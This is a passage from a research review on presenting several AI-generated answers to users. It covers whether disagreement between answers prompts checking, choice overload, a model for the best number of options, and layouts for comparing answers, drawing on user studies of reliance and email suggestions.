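Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion when a question has exactly one right answer. At least three answers in a 7–3 split must be wrong, and at least six in a 4–3–3 split. The split doesn't show which group is right, though the largest may well be right. In the worked example, the majority in a two-to-one split was right 72% of the time. If several answers could be acceptable, the user has to find a claim on which they contradict each other, such as the hour when quiet time starts, before concluding that any are wrong.

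## Whether people notice disagreement and use it well

The warning argument holds only if users notice when answers conflict and then check. People seem to notice conflicts in experiments that have them read every answer. They then follow the AI less often, but they reject good advice as well as bad, and most experiments gave them no way to look anything up.

### Noticing a conflict

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered from memory, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three comprehension questions. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers generated the passages with GPT-3.5 and edited them to differ only in the country and related details.

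People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity slightly lower, by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread among individuals), and scored slightly higher on comprehension, by 0.13. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

The comprehension result is the less certain of the two. Average scores were about the same whether the passages agreed or conflicted, and the gain appears only after adjusting for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right. In separate analyses, the gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. Lee and colleagues suggest that people with three passages went with the majority, or skimmed because they had more to read. The study used only one question, heavily edited passages and a model several generations old, so its exact numbers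 may not hold in other settings.

Swoopes and colleagues, whose puzzle about elder brothers appeared earlier, showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer and sets of ten answers to the same question. Using questionnaires, they found no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the model seemed. With so few people spread over four questions, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

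The interviews showed that some participants checked the ten answers against one another. After seeing conflicting solutions to the puzzle, one concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, whose question was who invented the lightbulb, took the variety as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable". The lightbulb answers gave different facts that may all have been true, so this reaction wasn't unreasonable. But it means designers can't count on variety to make people cautious.

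People also react to contradictions within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional model. Half of the responses were wrong. Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

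People agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, and still agreed 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when there was no explanation, so the contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having one. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers.

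All three studies showed conflicting answers to people who had agreed to read them. Lee and colleagues also excluded 33 people, mainly for inattention. Someone using a chatbot in a hurry may miss a conflict in the middle of a second draft, or never press the button that shows that draft.

### Following the AI less, but not more wisely

Among people in Lee and colleagues' study whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to the AI's answer after reading one passage or several that agreed. When three passages conflicted, only 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. This lower rate seems to support the warning argument only if we combine the cases where the AI was right with those where it was wrong.

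| Passages | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Three that conflicted | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

Conflict made people more likely to resist the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Of the 16 people who resisted a divided majority, 11 rejected the right answer and five kept it. These numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that people resisted more when the majority was wrong.

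Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar trade-off with panels of AI advisers. They had 260 people make 50 predictions each. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, then made a final prediction. Each adviser was right in exactly 70% of cases. In two of the three tasks, people's final predictions were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Five advisers brought no further gain.

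The table covers people with three advisers, in cases where their first prediction differed from the majority's.

| Task | Accepted a correct majority: unanimous panel | Split panel | Kept own right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A split panel helped people keep their own right answers, but it also led them to reject far more good advice. Overall, people who initially disagreed with the majority ended up right about half the time with a split panel, and slightly more often with a unanimous one. The advisers probably split on harder cases, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

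Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because a single dissenter among five advisers made people less likely to conform, but their results on reoffending are a reason for caution. When one adviser dissented, people accepted a correct majority 35% of the time, down from 68% with a unanimous panel. They were no better at keeping their own right answers (50%, compared with 58%, a difference that could easily be chance). When the panel split three to two, advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and people became less confident on two of them.

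A second opinion can have the same drawback. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw another person's judgment of each review. They accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only the AI's judgment, but they rejected more of its correct judgments. They also took longer, and their accuracy wasn't significantly different. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

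The reduction in accepted mistakes was the larger effect, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Suppose a second opinion stops someone from accepting 12% of the AI's mistakes but makes them reject an extra 4% of its correct judgments. Over 20 reviews, the AI is wrong 5 times and right 15 times, so the person gains 0.6 right answers (12% of 5) and loses 0.6 (4% of 15). As models improve, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct judgments that people might reject, so the disagreement people see has to be better targeted.

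### When agreement matters more than disagreement

Showing several answers also reveals when they agree, and seeing agreement can affect people more than seeing conflict does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw a recommendation from GPT-5.1 based on both photographs and technical details. Half also saw two partial assessments, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical details alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial assessments agreed.

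When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also reduced how often people overruled wrong ones, from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing conflicting assessments had almost no effect.

In this experiment, people were right to ignore conflicts between the assessments, which were unrelated to whether the recommendation was correct, but they were wrong to find agreement reassuring. Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points on the cars where the assessments agreed, because participants followed the AI more and it was better at the task than most of them. If the AI had been worse at the task than its users, the same reassurance would have lowered accuracy.

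The results for conflict may differ because the studies were designed differently. Each price was either reasonable or too high, so when the two partial assessments conflicted, one of them always matched the overall recommendation. Participants therefore saw two verdicts against one. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a disagreeing second opinion meant one verdict on each side.

Mishra and colleagues point out that the partial assessments came from separate calls to the same model, so they could share blind spots. Sets of candidate answers drawn from one model have the same problem. One of Swoopes and colleagues' participants, who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Jupiter is denser, so this did no harm, but seeing ten answers had removed this participant's reason to check.

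### Four ways to respond to a conflict

People who notice a conflict can check elsewhere, follow the majority, pick the answer that fits what they already believed, or give up on the AI. Participants in these studies described all four. To compare them, take the earlier example, in which a model's three answers split two to one and the majority is right 72% of the time. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and the user alone is right 64% of the time, the average before advice in Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks.

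| Response | Right answers in 100 such splits |
|---|---|
| Check a source that is right 95% of the time | 95 |
| Follow the majority | 72 |
| Pick the answer that fits a prior belief | 64 |
| Give up on the AI and answer alone | 64 |

Someone who saw only one of the three answers and accepted it would have been right 57 times. All four ways of responding improve on that, but the last two do so only because this user is fairly good at the task. A user who was guessing would be right 50 times and would do better to accept any one of the model's answers. Relying on prior knowledge beats following the majority only for someone who is right more than 72% of the time on such questions.

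Picking the answer that fits a prior belief can also create false confidence. One of Lee and colleagues' participants noted that one of the AI's two answers matched their own earlier answer, "so that may suggest it could be correct". But when a question has two plausible answers and the AI gives both, everyone will find a match for their own belief, so the match is no evidence that the belief is correct.

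When people ask for advice, the point is often to choose what suits them. A participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study who had asked about work-life balance said that more responses increased their trust, because they could always find something they approved of. This is fine for deciding whether to take up running or call friends more often, but it's more worrying when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine and keeps the one answer out of ten in favor of stopping.

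Giving up on the AI makes sense when users have better information or can safely leave the question open. It hurts them if they also distrust the AI on questions it would have answered well. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate models of different accuracy. Showing three passages lowered opinions of the AI by a similar amount even as the simulated accuracy approached 98%, so people could end up distrusting a very good model because of a few visible mistakes.

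### When most of the answers are wrong

Following the majority works only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong on the question at hand. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to answer. Suppose there is one right answer and one tempting wrong one:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

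When an error is systematic, following the majority is therefore worse than accepting a single answer, and adding more answers makes it worse still. In the elder-brother puzzle, someone who saw one of GPT-4's ten answers at random and relied on its opening would wrongly pick Keira 80% of the time. Someone who saw three and followed the majority would pick her 93% of the time. In half of those wrong picks, the user would have read and dismissed an answer that named Clarissa.

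People find the majority persuasive even when it contradicts what they know. In Lee and colleagues' study, when two of the three passages gave Germany as the answer, 11 of the 16 people who had correctly chosen the United Kingdom gave up their answer. A participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's study said that when the AI repeatedly gave views different from their own, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it".

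Reading the reasons behind the answers can sometimes expose a systematic error that counting the answers can't. Keira is the oldest in her family, so a user who works through the puzzle can reject every answer that names her. This doesn't work for the Nobel question, because both sets of passages gave plausible accounts of universities and research institutes. The user has to look up the number of laureates.

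### How often people check

Lee and colleagues told participants not to search for information, so their study couldn't measure whether disagreement prompts people to search, which is the response the warning argument depends on most. Kim and colleagues also asked people not to search the web, but half of Theta's responses included three links to outside sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one.

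When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link usually got the question wrong too, but they were right more often than people who ignored the links (37.0% vs. 24.2%). Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on each question. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

In an earlier part of the same research, 16 people thought aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. When they noticed inconsistencies, they often asked it follow-up questions. ChatGPT first gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla's first car came out, and later gave 2006. The participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions about individual facts. A conflict can therefore prompt real effort, but asking the model again is a weaker check than consulting an outside source, because the model can repeat the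 same systematic error when asked about its own answers.

Records of ordinary use suggest that people usually don't visibly check what a chatbot tells them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify user replies in almost 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Some of the other users may have looked things up without mentioning it. The conversations didn't involve sets of candidate answers, so they give only a rough idea of how much existing checking such sets could build on.

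One way to get more value from disagreement is to let people choose when to see a second opinion. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, 336 people judged movie reviews with an AI's advice, and some could request another person's opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than similar people without the option, and they didn't reject more of its correct judgments. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. When everyone who had the option was counted, including those who never used it, people still rejected more of the AI's correct judgments.

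Another approach is to have someone else settle the disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two procedures across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who answers independently breaks the tie. Using a tiebreaker produced more accurate decisions. People seldom changed their minds when correct AI advice contradicted them, whereas independent tiebreakers tended to agree with the AI when it was right. The procedure requires a second person, who might be available for a difficult scan in a hospital but won't be when someone asks a chatbot about Nobel laureates.

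## How many options to show

The choice argument depends on the benefit of comparing options being greater than the effort, which can't be true for every number of options. Each extra answer takes about as long to read as the one before, but it is less likely to be the best so far. If all the answers are equally promising, the second has a one in two chance of being better than the first, while the sixth has a one in six chance of being better than the previous five.

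The time users have to read the answers usually limits how many to show more than the time needed to generate them. *PARALLELPROMPT* (2025) reports that when a system generates several outputs in parallel, the total time stays roughly constant as their number grows. The computing cost still rises.

### What choice overload is

Choice overload happens when having more options makes people choose worse or makes them less willing to choose. For example, someone might skim 12 cover letters and send a weak one, when they would have picked a better one from a set of three. They might also look at all 12 and give up.

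A person can take longer to decide without being overloaded. Spending ten minutes on six letters instead of four minutes on two may well be worth the extra time if the chosen letter is much better. Regret is different again, because it concerns the options the person turned down. Someone can pick the best of six letters and still wonder about one of the others. People can also feel overloaded and still choose well. In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), people reported more overload and confusion as sets grew from four options to 24, but those ratings don't measure how good their choices were.

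Researchers don't always distinguish regret from other signs of choice overload. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) treats regret as one of four interchangeable measures of overload, along with low satisfaction or confidence, putting off the choice, and switching to another option later.

### Jam, chocolate and an average near zero

The idea became famous through a 2000 study by the psychologists Iyengar and Lepper. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes how Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either six or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but 30% of the people who saw six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In a second experiment, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their pick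 than people who chose from six (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale).

The effect has been hard to reproduce. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no sign of overload. His dissertation, *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, covers three such replications with 850 participants in all, and none found the effect.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The results varied far more than chance would explain, with large effects in both directions. Removing the 12 most extreme results left the average at zero and eliminated most of the unexplained variation. Published papers reported more overload than unpublished ones, and later studies reported less than earlier ones. This pattern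 is common when a surprising finding is published first and weaker results follow.

For AI interfaces, the bigger limitation is the size of the sets. The "small" sets in these experiments had seven options on average and the large ones 34. No large set had fewer than ten. The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether to show three answers instead of one, or six instead of three. The closest comparisons had mixed results. One experiment with 69 people found less satisfaction with ten products than with three, a medium-sized effect of 0.48, while another with 280 people found almost no difference between three red wines and 12.

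### When overload appears

The average effect of showing more options can be near zero even when more options help some people and hurt others. In one of Chernev's early experiments, people chose from either 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger set helped those who had an ideal chocolate in mind and hurt those who didn't.

Chernev and colleagues looked for such conditions across 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found four that make overload more likely, and once they took these into account, the overall effect of having more options was significant. The table gives examples of the conditions for AI answers.

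| Condition that favors overload | AI answers that meet it | AI answers that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The set is complex, with no clear winner | Three long travel plans, each better in some respect | One reply that accepts and one that declines |
| The task is difficult | Long drafts to compare with five minutes left | Four pictures in a grid |
| The person is unsure what they want | Ideas for handling a neighbor's barking dog | Wordings for a message the writer has already planned |
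| The person mainly wants to save effort | A routine work email | A search for story ideas |

Long answers are the clearest concern because they usually differ in many ways at once. In experiments collected by Scheibehenne and colleagues, people were less satisfied after choosing from 30 pencils than from six when the pencils differed in six attributes (an effect of 0.81), but not when they differed in only one. The same pattern appeared when MP3 players differed in nine attributes rather than four, and two business plans can easily differ in more than nine.

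AI suggestions are also unfamiliar, since the model writes new ones each time. Iyengar and Lepper chose exotic products so that shoppers couldn't just pick a product they already liked. But someone who asks an AI for help with an email often knows what they want to say, so they can quickly discard a draft that says the wrong thing, much as the people with an ideal chocolate in mind could ignore most of the box.

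Declining to choose is less of a loss for a user who dislikes all four pictures than for a shopper who can't decide and goes home without jam, because the user can ask for four more or do without. But the options add up. Three rounds of four pictures make 12, and the user can still ask for a fourth round. The jam study and its successors used fixed assortments, so their results don't cover what happens when people can keep asking for more options.

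These conditions deserve some caution because Scheibehenne also ran six laboratory experiments with 595 people for his dissertation, testing conditions that earlier research had suggested, and ruled out most of them as explanations. The four conditions are reasonable warnings for designers, but designers can't use them to work out how many answers to show.

### A simple model of the best number

A rough calculation shows what the best number depends on. Suppose the answers a model might give vary in value to the user along a bell curve. Measure value in standard deviations, so that an average answer is worth 0 and a fairly good one is worth 1. The net gain from showing k answers is then

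net gain = r · √(1 − ρ) · m_k − c · k

- m_k is the average value of the best of k independent answers. It starts at 0 for one answer and grows more and more slowly.
- r is how well the user judges, measured as the correlation between their impression of an answer and its true value. It is 1 for someone who always spots the best answer and 0 for someone who picks blindly. On average, only a fraction r of the favorite's apparent lead is real.
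- ρ is how alike the answers are in value. If the model has misunderstood the request, for example, every answer suffers, and choosing among them can't fix that. Only the remaining share of the variation, 1 − ρ, leaves room for choice, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ).
- c is the cost of reading one answer, in the same units as value.

The table takes a perfect judge (r = 1) and a reading cost of c = 0.15.

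| Answers shown (k) | Best of k (m_k) | Net gain if answers are independent (ρ = 0) | Net gain if answers are much alike (ρ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 0.37 | −0.27 |

With independent answers, the best number is four. A fifth would add 0.13 to the value of the best answer, less than the 0.15 deducted for reading it. With ρ = 0.75, every gain is half as large, and the best number falls to two. Zero represents an average answer with no deduction for reading, so negative figures don't mean the answers are useless. The relevant comparison is with the first row.

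When answers are independent, showing two options instead of one gains 0.41, while three, four and five options are within 0.03 of each other. Making the options different matters more than the exact number. Two independent answers are worth much more than any number of similar ones, so an interface gains less if it simply samples repeatedly from a model that keeps producing the same few ideas.

The user's judgment affects the best number of answers in the same way variety does. A user with r = 0.5 who sees independent answers gets the same results as the perfect judge with ρ = 0.75, so two is again the best number. If the user judges poorly and the answers are also alike, a second answer adds only 0.14, and the interface should show one. The best number can be much higher when answers are quick to read. At c = 0.05, which might suit pictures that people take in at a glance, a perfect judge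 with independent answers does best with ten.

The model leaves out choice overload because it assumes r stays the same however many answers are shown. Suppose a user judges three answers carefully (r = 0.8) but skims six (r = 0.5). If the answers are independent, the user's pick is worth 0.68 on average from three and 0.63 from six. The user chooses worse from the larger set even before counting reading time, which is choice overload in the strict sense.

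These values are illustrative, and the model simplifies in other ways. It treats every answer as equally promising, although a top-k list ranks answers by how likely the AI estimates them to be. It also uses the same number of answers for every request, whereas prediction sets grow when the AI is less certain. Finally, it leaves out what users might learn from disagreement between answers.

### One, three or six email suggestions

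Buschek and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study to compare different numbers of phrase suggestions. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, further trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Each of 156 people wrote four short emails, such as a birthday message to a boss abroad or a request for a job reference. They wrote one email without suggestions and the others with one, three or six suggestions at a time. A list of phrases of up to four words appeared whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second, and disappeared if they went on typing.

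| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which people accepted a suggestion | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted suggestions that people then edited | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Time to find and pick a suggestion | – | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Time to write the email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |
| People who found the number "just right" | – | 34% | 62% | 44% |

People accepted suggestions significantly more often when they had a choice, and they edited them less, which suggests that the phrases were closer to what they wanted. But emails with six suggestions took significantly longer to write than emails with one or none. Emails with three suggestions took 21 seconds longer than emails with one, though that difference could be due to chance.

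Showing three options looks like the best compromise here. Going from three to six raised acceptance by only four points and added 38 seconds to each email. It also didn't increase the amount of suggested text in the emails, which averaged 21.5 suggested words with three options and 19.7 with six.

The extra suggestions also helped less than independent ones would have. If each phrase had an independent 10% chance of suiting the writer, people would have accepted a phrase from 27% of lists of three and 47% of lists of six. The actual figures were 15% and 19%. The phrases may have been too alike, since the system showed the most likely ones without trying to vary them, and a few participants asked for more variety in meaning. Or people may have typed past most lists without reading them, in which case adding suggestions would not have raised acceptance much. The study didn't track where people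 looked, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

About 60% of the participants weren't native English speakers, and they benefited more from the suggestions. They accepted a suggestion from 17% of lists, compared with 12% for native speakers, and adding options raised their acceptance rate more. Suggestions also slowed them down less. With a single suggestion, they wrote slightly faster than with none (215 seconds against 234), while native speakers wrote slightly slower (148 against 140), though both differences are uncertain. A native speaker can often type a phrase faster than find it in a list, but a non-native speaker looking for an idiomatic way to ask a favor may find a phrase they couldn't have written themselves.

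Higher acceptance doesn't prove that the phrases were better, though. Buschek and colleagues point out that non-native speakers might have accepted more phrases because they found problems harder to spot. In the model's terms, they may have had more to gain from a good phrase but a lower r. Non-native speakers also felt less strongly that they were the author of the email, although most people in both groups still felt they were. Nobody rated the finished emails, so it is unknown whether three suggestions produced better emails than one did.

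The patterns are more useful today than the exact numbers. A quarter of the participants asked for better suggestions, and a current model would write far more fluent ones. If the first suggestion is usually good, a second has less room to improve on it. Current products also offer whole drafts, which take much longer to read than four words.

### Newer systems and longer answers

The closest recent test of set size, *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), used data analyses instead of emails. Its 48 participants considered questions such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Statisticians can analyze the same data in several defensible ways, and for these questions the results ranged from negative to positive. Participants stated their beliefs before and after reviewing AI-generated analyses. Each person saw one analysis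 for one question and either three or nine for another.

When people saw only one analysis, it was always the one with the most extreme result in one direction or the other, and they moved considerably toward it. When they saw several, the weight they gave the extreme results fell by 0.28, on a scale from 0 (ignoring a result) to 1 (adopting it completely). They also spent 138 seconds longer and reported more mental effort. Two-thirds preferred seeing several analyses.

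Showing nine analyses instead of three reduced the weight people gave extreme results by only a further 0.08, which is well within chance for a study of this size, and took about 26 seconds longer. The benefit of three probably depends on the researchers' choice of the lowest, middle and highest of the nine results, which covered the full range. Three random samples from a model could easily all fall at one end. The comparison with a single analysis also favors showing several, because the single analysis was the most extreme one and a typical result would have misled people less. Still, people seldom thought of alternatives by themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different analysis.

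In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) report what looks like overload with larger sets. They asked 156 students to pick the best of two, eight or 16 AI-generated drone designs, and the students found it less often among eight or 16 than between two. When the students saw only performance figures, 155 picked the better of two designs, but only 66 picked the best of 16.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each number of options went with a different design problem, so the problems with more options may have been harder in other ways. Someone guessing would be right half the time with two designs but only 6% of the time with 16, so 42% with 16 is far better than chance. A student who misses the best of 16 may also still pick a better drone than the best of two. If the designs vary independently, even someone with r = 0.5 would pick a design averaging 0.88 standard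 deviations above the mean from 16 options, compared with 0.56 for a perfect judge of two. The study does show that how a set presents each option can matter as much as its size. When pictures appeared beside the figures for the two drones, 55 of the 155 students switched to the worse design, which looked more conventional.

For text, there is little evidence on small numbers of options. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people wrote better essays with help from one language model than with none, but adding a second made no significant further difference. The two models played complementary roles, so the study didn't simply compare one draft with two. In Lee and colleagues' study of conflicting passages, comprehension improved significantly with two passages but not with three. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) piloted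 six recommendations, each with an explanation written by a language model, and cut the number to four after participants felt overwhelmed. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises against showing too many options and recommends making them diverse and easy to tell apart. This general advice fits these results but doesn't specify a number.

A number of options that suits short phrases won't suit long answers, probably mainly because long answers take longer to read. In Buschek and colleagues' study, each extra phrase added about 0.6 seconds to the time people took to choose. The phrases change with every list, so people can't learn where to look the way they can in a familiar menu. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people took an average of 80.7 seconds to review one language model response, more than 130 times as long. At that rate, three responses would take about four minutes and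 six would take about eight. A better travel plan is worth more than a better phrase, so the extra reading can still be worthwhile, but only if the plans differ enough.

In the same experiment, people needed only 55.0 seconds to review the response when the model asked clarifying questions before answering. That figure excludes the time they spent on the questions, so the saving may be small or nonexistent. But if three travel plans would differ mainly because the user hasn't given a budget, the model can ask for it in one line, and the user then has one plan to read instead of three.

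## Layouts that help people compare answers

Someone who reads six long answers one after another may have forgotten much of the first by the end of the sixth. An interface can make comparison easier by lining up matching parts, sorting the answers, hiding what they share or merging them into one text. It can also let the user choose a direction before the AI writes anything long. Most of these methods reduce reading by fixing in advance which differences the user sees, so a wrong guess about what matters to the user can hide an important difference.

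Suppose a parent asks for a plan for a long weekend in Lisbon with a six-year-old and gets six plans of 400 words each.

| Layout | What the parent would see | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Six full plans in columns | Nothing, but they have to find the matching parts themselves |
| Matching passages in one color | Six full plans, with sentences about the aquarium in yellow and sentences about transport in blue | Little, unless they skip colored sentences |
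| Map | Six dots on a chart of cost against pace, each of which opens a plan | Any difference that isn't cost or pace |
| Differences only | "Rent a car", "take the train to Sintra", "skip the castle" | The context, and the advice that all six plans share |
| Merged answer | One plan, with a note that two of the six visit the tile museum on Monday and a third says it closes on Mondays | The six plans as wholes |

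### Side by side or one at a time

Placing answers next to each other can change which one people prefer. Psychologists call judging options side by side joint evaluation, and judging each one without seeing the others separate evaluation. Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Say a parent wants a plan for a day out with a six-year-old. One plan involves 90 minutes of walking and has messy formatting, while another involves 150 minutes and looks neat. A parent who sees only one plan may not know whether 150 minutes is a lot for a six-year-old, but can tell at once whether the page is neat. So the neat plan might get the higher rating when people judge the plans separately, but lose when they see both and notice the extra hour of walking.

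Joint evaluation gives the better result here because the walking, unlike the formatting, affects the trip. But it can also exaggerate small differences. A plan with 16 sights looks richer than one with 14, but the family will take only one trip and probably won't miss the two extra sights.

People's preferences in a side-by-side comparison also depend on what they are choosing for. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people replies from three AI advisors to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One advisor recommended the decision that the person's values favored, but for other reasons. Another argued from those values but reached the opposite decision, and the third matched the person's values in both its reasons and its decision. When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the advisor with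 matching reasons and the opposite decision 40% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the one that matched on both. That lead disappeared when they considered using the advisors for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting for them. Everyone saw the three replies together, so the study can't show how people would have rated each one alone.

### Coloring passages that play the same role

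*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) introduced Positional Diction Clustering, which finds sentences that serve the same purpose in different answers.

1. Put every sentence in its own group.
2. Score each pair of sentences by how many exact words they share, relative to their combined length.
3. Starting with the most similar pair, merge two sentences' groups if the sentences are similar enough in wording and in their position within the answer. At least 70% of the sentences in the merged group must come from different answers.
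4. Give each group a color. A sentence that matches nothing stays alone.

"Start Saturday at the Oceanarium" and "Spend Saturday morning at the Oceanarium" share four words, so they would probably get the same color if both came early in their plans. "Begin with the aquarium" might not match either sentence. "Rent a car for Sintra" and "Don't rent a car for Sintra" would match easily, so two sentences with the same color cover the same point but may disagree about it.

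Gero and colleagues tested the coloring together with several other kinds of highlighting. Twenty-four graduate students each used the interface with highlighting and a plain scrolling list. In one task, they picked and edited one of nine AI rewrites of an email, such as a request to a professor for a recommendation. The highlighting did not significantly change how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Some students liked seeing all nine emails at once, while others found it overwhelming.

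In the other task, students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more differences with the highlighting. They also worked longer, 9.7 minutes versus 8.8, and people who spent longer tended to find more. Some of the gain may have come from persistence, which the researchers count as a benefit of the interface. The score was the number of differences listed, so it doesn't show whether anyone chose a better model.

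The coloring was the most popular feature in that task, partly because it let people skip text. One student said of sentences in a familiar color, "I didn't read the sentence completely". Skipping text saves time, but it could make the reader miss the "don't" in the advice about the car. In a separate case study, by contrast, a participant working on trademark law compared the adjectives in otherwise similar sentences.

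The method also needs a moderate amount of repetition among the answers. When another participant generated poems and story continuations, the answers varied so much that the interface colored nothing. In other cases it colored so much that the groups were hard to tell apart. The six Lisbon plans are fewer than the nine emails but probably longer, so it's unclear from these results whether color would help the parent. Even with ten answers, color may not reduce effort, since Swoopes and colleagues found no significant effect on mental workload when they used the same coloring in their small trust study.

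### Sorting answers along named dimensions

While coloring works on existing answers, *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing tool that has a model list the dimensions along which answers could differ before writing any. For the Lisbon trip, the model might list pace, cost and main activity, with several values for each. The tool picks one value at random from each dimension, such as "relaxed, cheap, beaches", and has the model write an answer to fit, repeating this until it has 40 answers. The user chooses one or two dimensions as the axes of a map, and each answer appears as a dot that opens into a summary or the full text.

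This also helps make the answers less alike, because the random values push the model away from its usual answer. But the answers may not cover the map evenly. A map with three levels of pace and three of cost has nine cells, and six randomly chosen plans would fill only four or five of them on average. The cell for "packed and cheap" may be empty only by chance. *Luminate* lets users ask for more answers with chosen values, which could fill the gap.

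In the user study, 14 professional writers worked with the tool for up to 25 minutes. All of them said the dimensions helped them think about what mattered for the task, and ten preferred the tool to ChatGPT for creative writing. The study had no group without the tool, so this comparison relied on their memories of using ChatGPT, and nobody rated the texts they produced.

The writers used the tool less than their ratings suggested. On average, each writer entered 4.3 prompts, enough to generate about 170 answers, but looked at only 13.8 of them. They selected a dimension for the map 1.8 times on average, and some never did. Several found 40 answers overwhelming, and two suggested starting with fewer and simpler ones. Eight of the writers later tried the tool in their own work over about two weeks and still preferred it for brainstorming.

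How useful a map is depends on its axes. The model regularly suggested "creativity", from least to most, although writers rarely want a less creative text. For a request about what the world thinks of Peruvian food, it suggested gender. If it left out walking distance for the Lisbon trip, a plan full of steep climbs could appear right next to one that used trams. Users can add their own dimensions, but they have to think of them first. *Evalet* (2025) instead splits each answer into fragments according to what they do, then maps the fragments separately for each criterion.

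### Showing only the differences

If five plans begin with the same paragraph about the airport, the parent needs to read it only once. Gero and colleagues' interface included three simpler ways to separate shared text from new text.

The first layout highlights long passages that appear word for word in several answers. It highlights at most one passage for every two answers, up to a maximum of 12, so six answers would have at most three. In practice, the matches were mostly stock phrases such as "However, it is important to note".

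A second view highlights the five most distinctive words in each answer, using a score from document search called TF-IDF. In its standard form, the score is

score = times the word appears in this answer × ln(number of answers ÷ number of answers containing the word)

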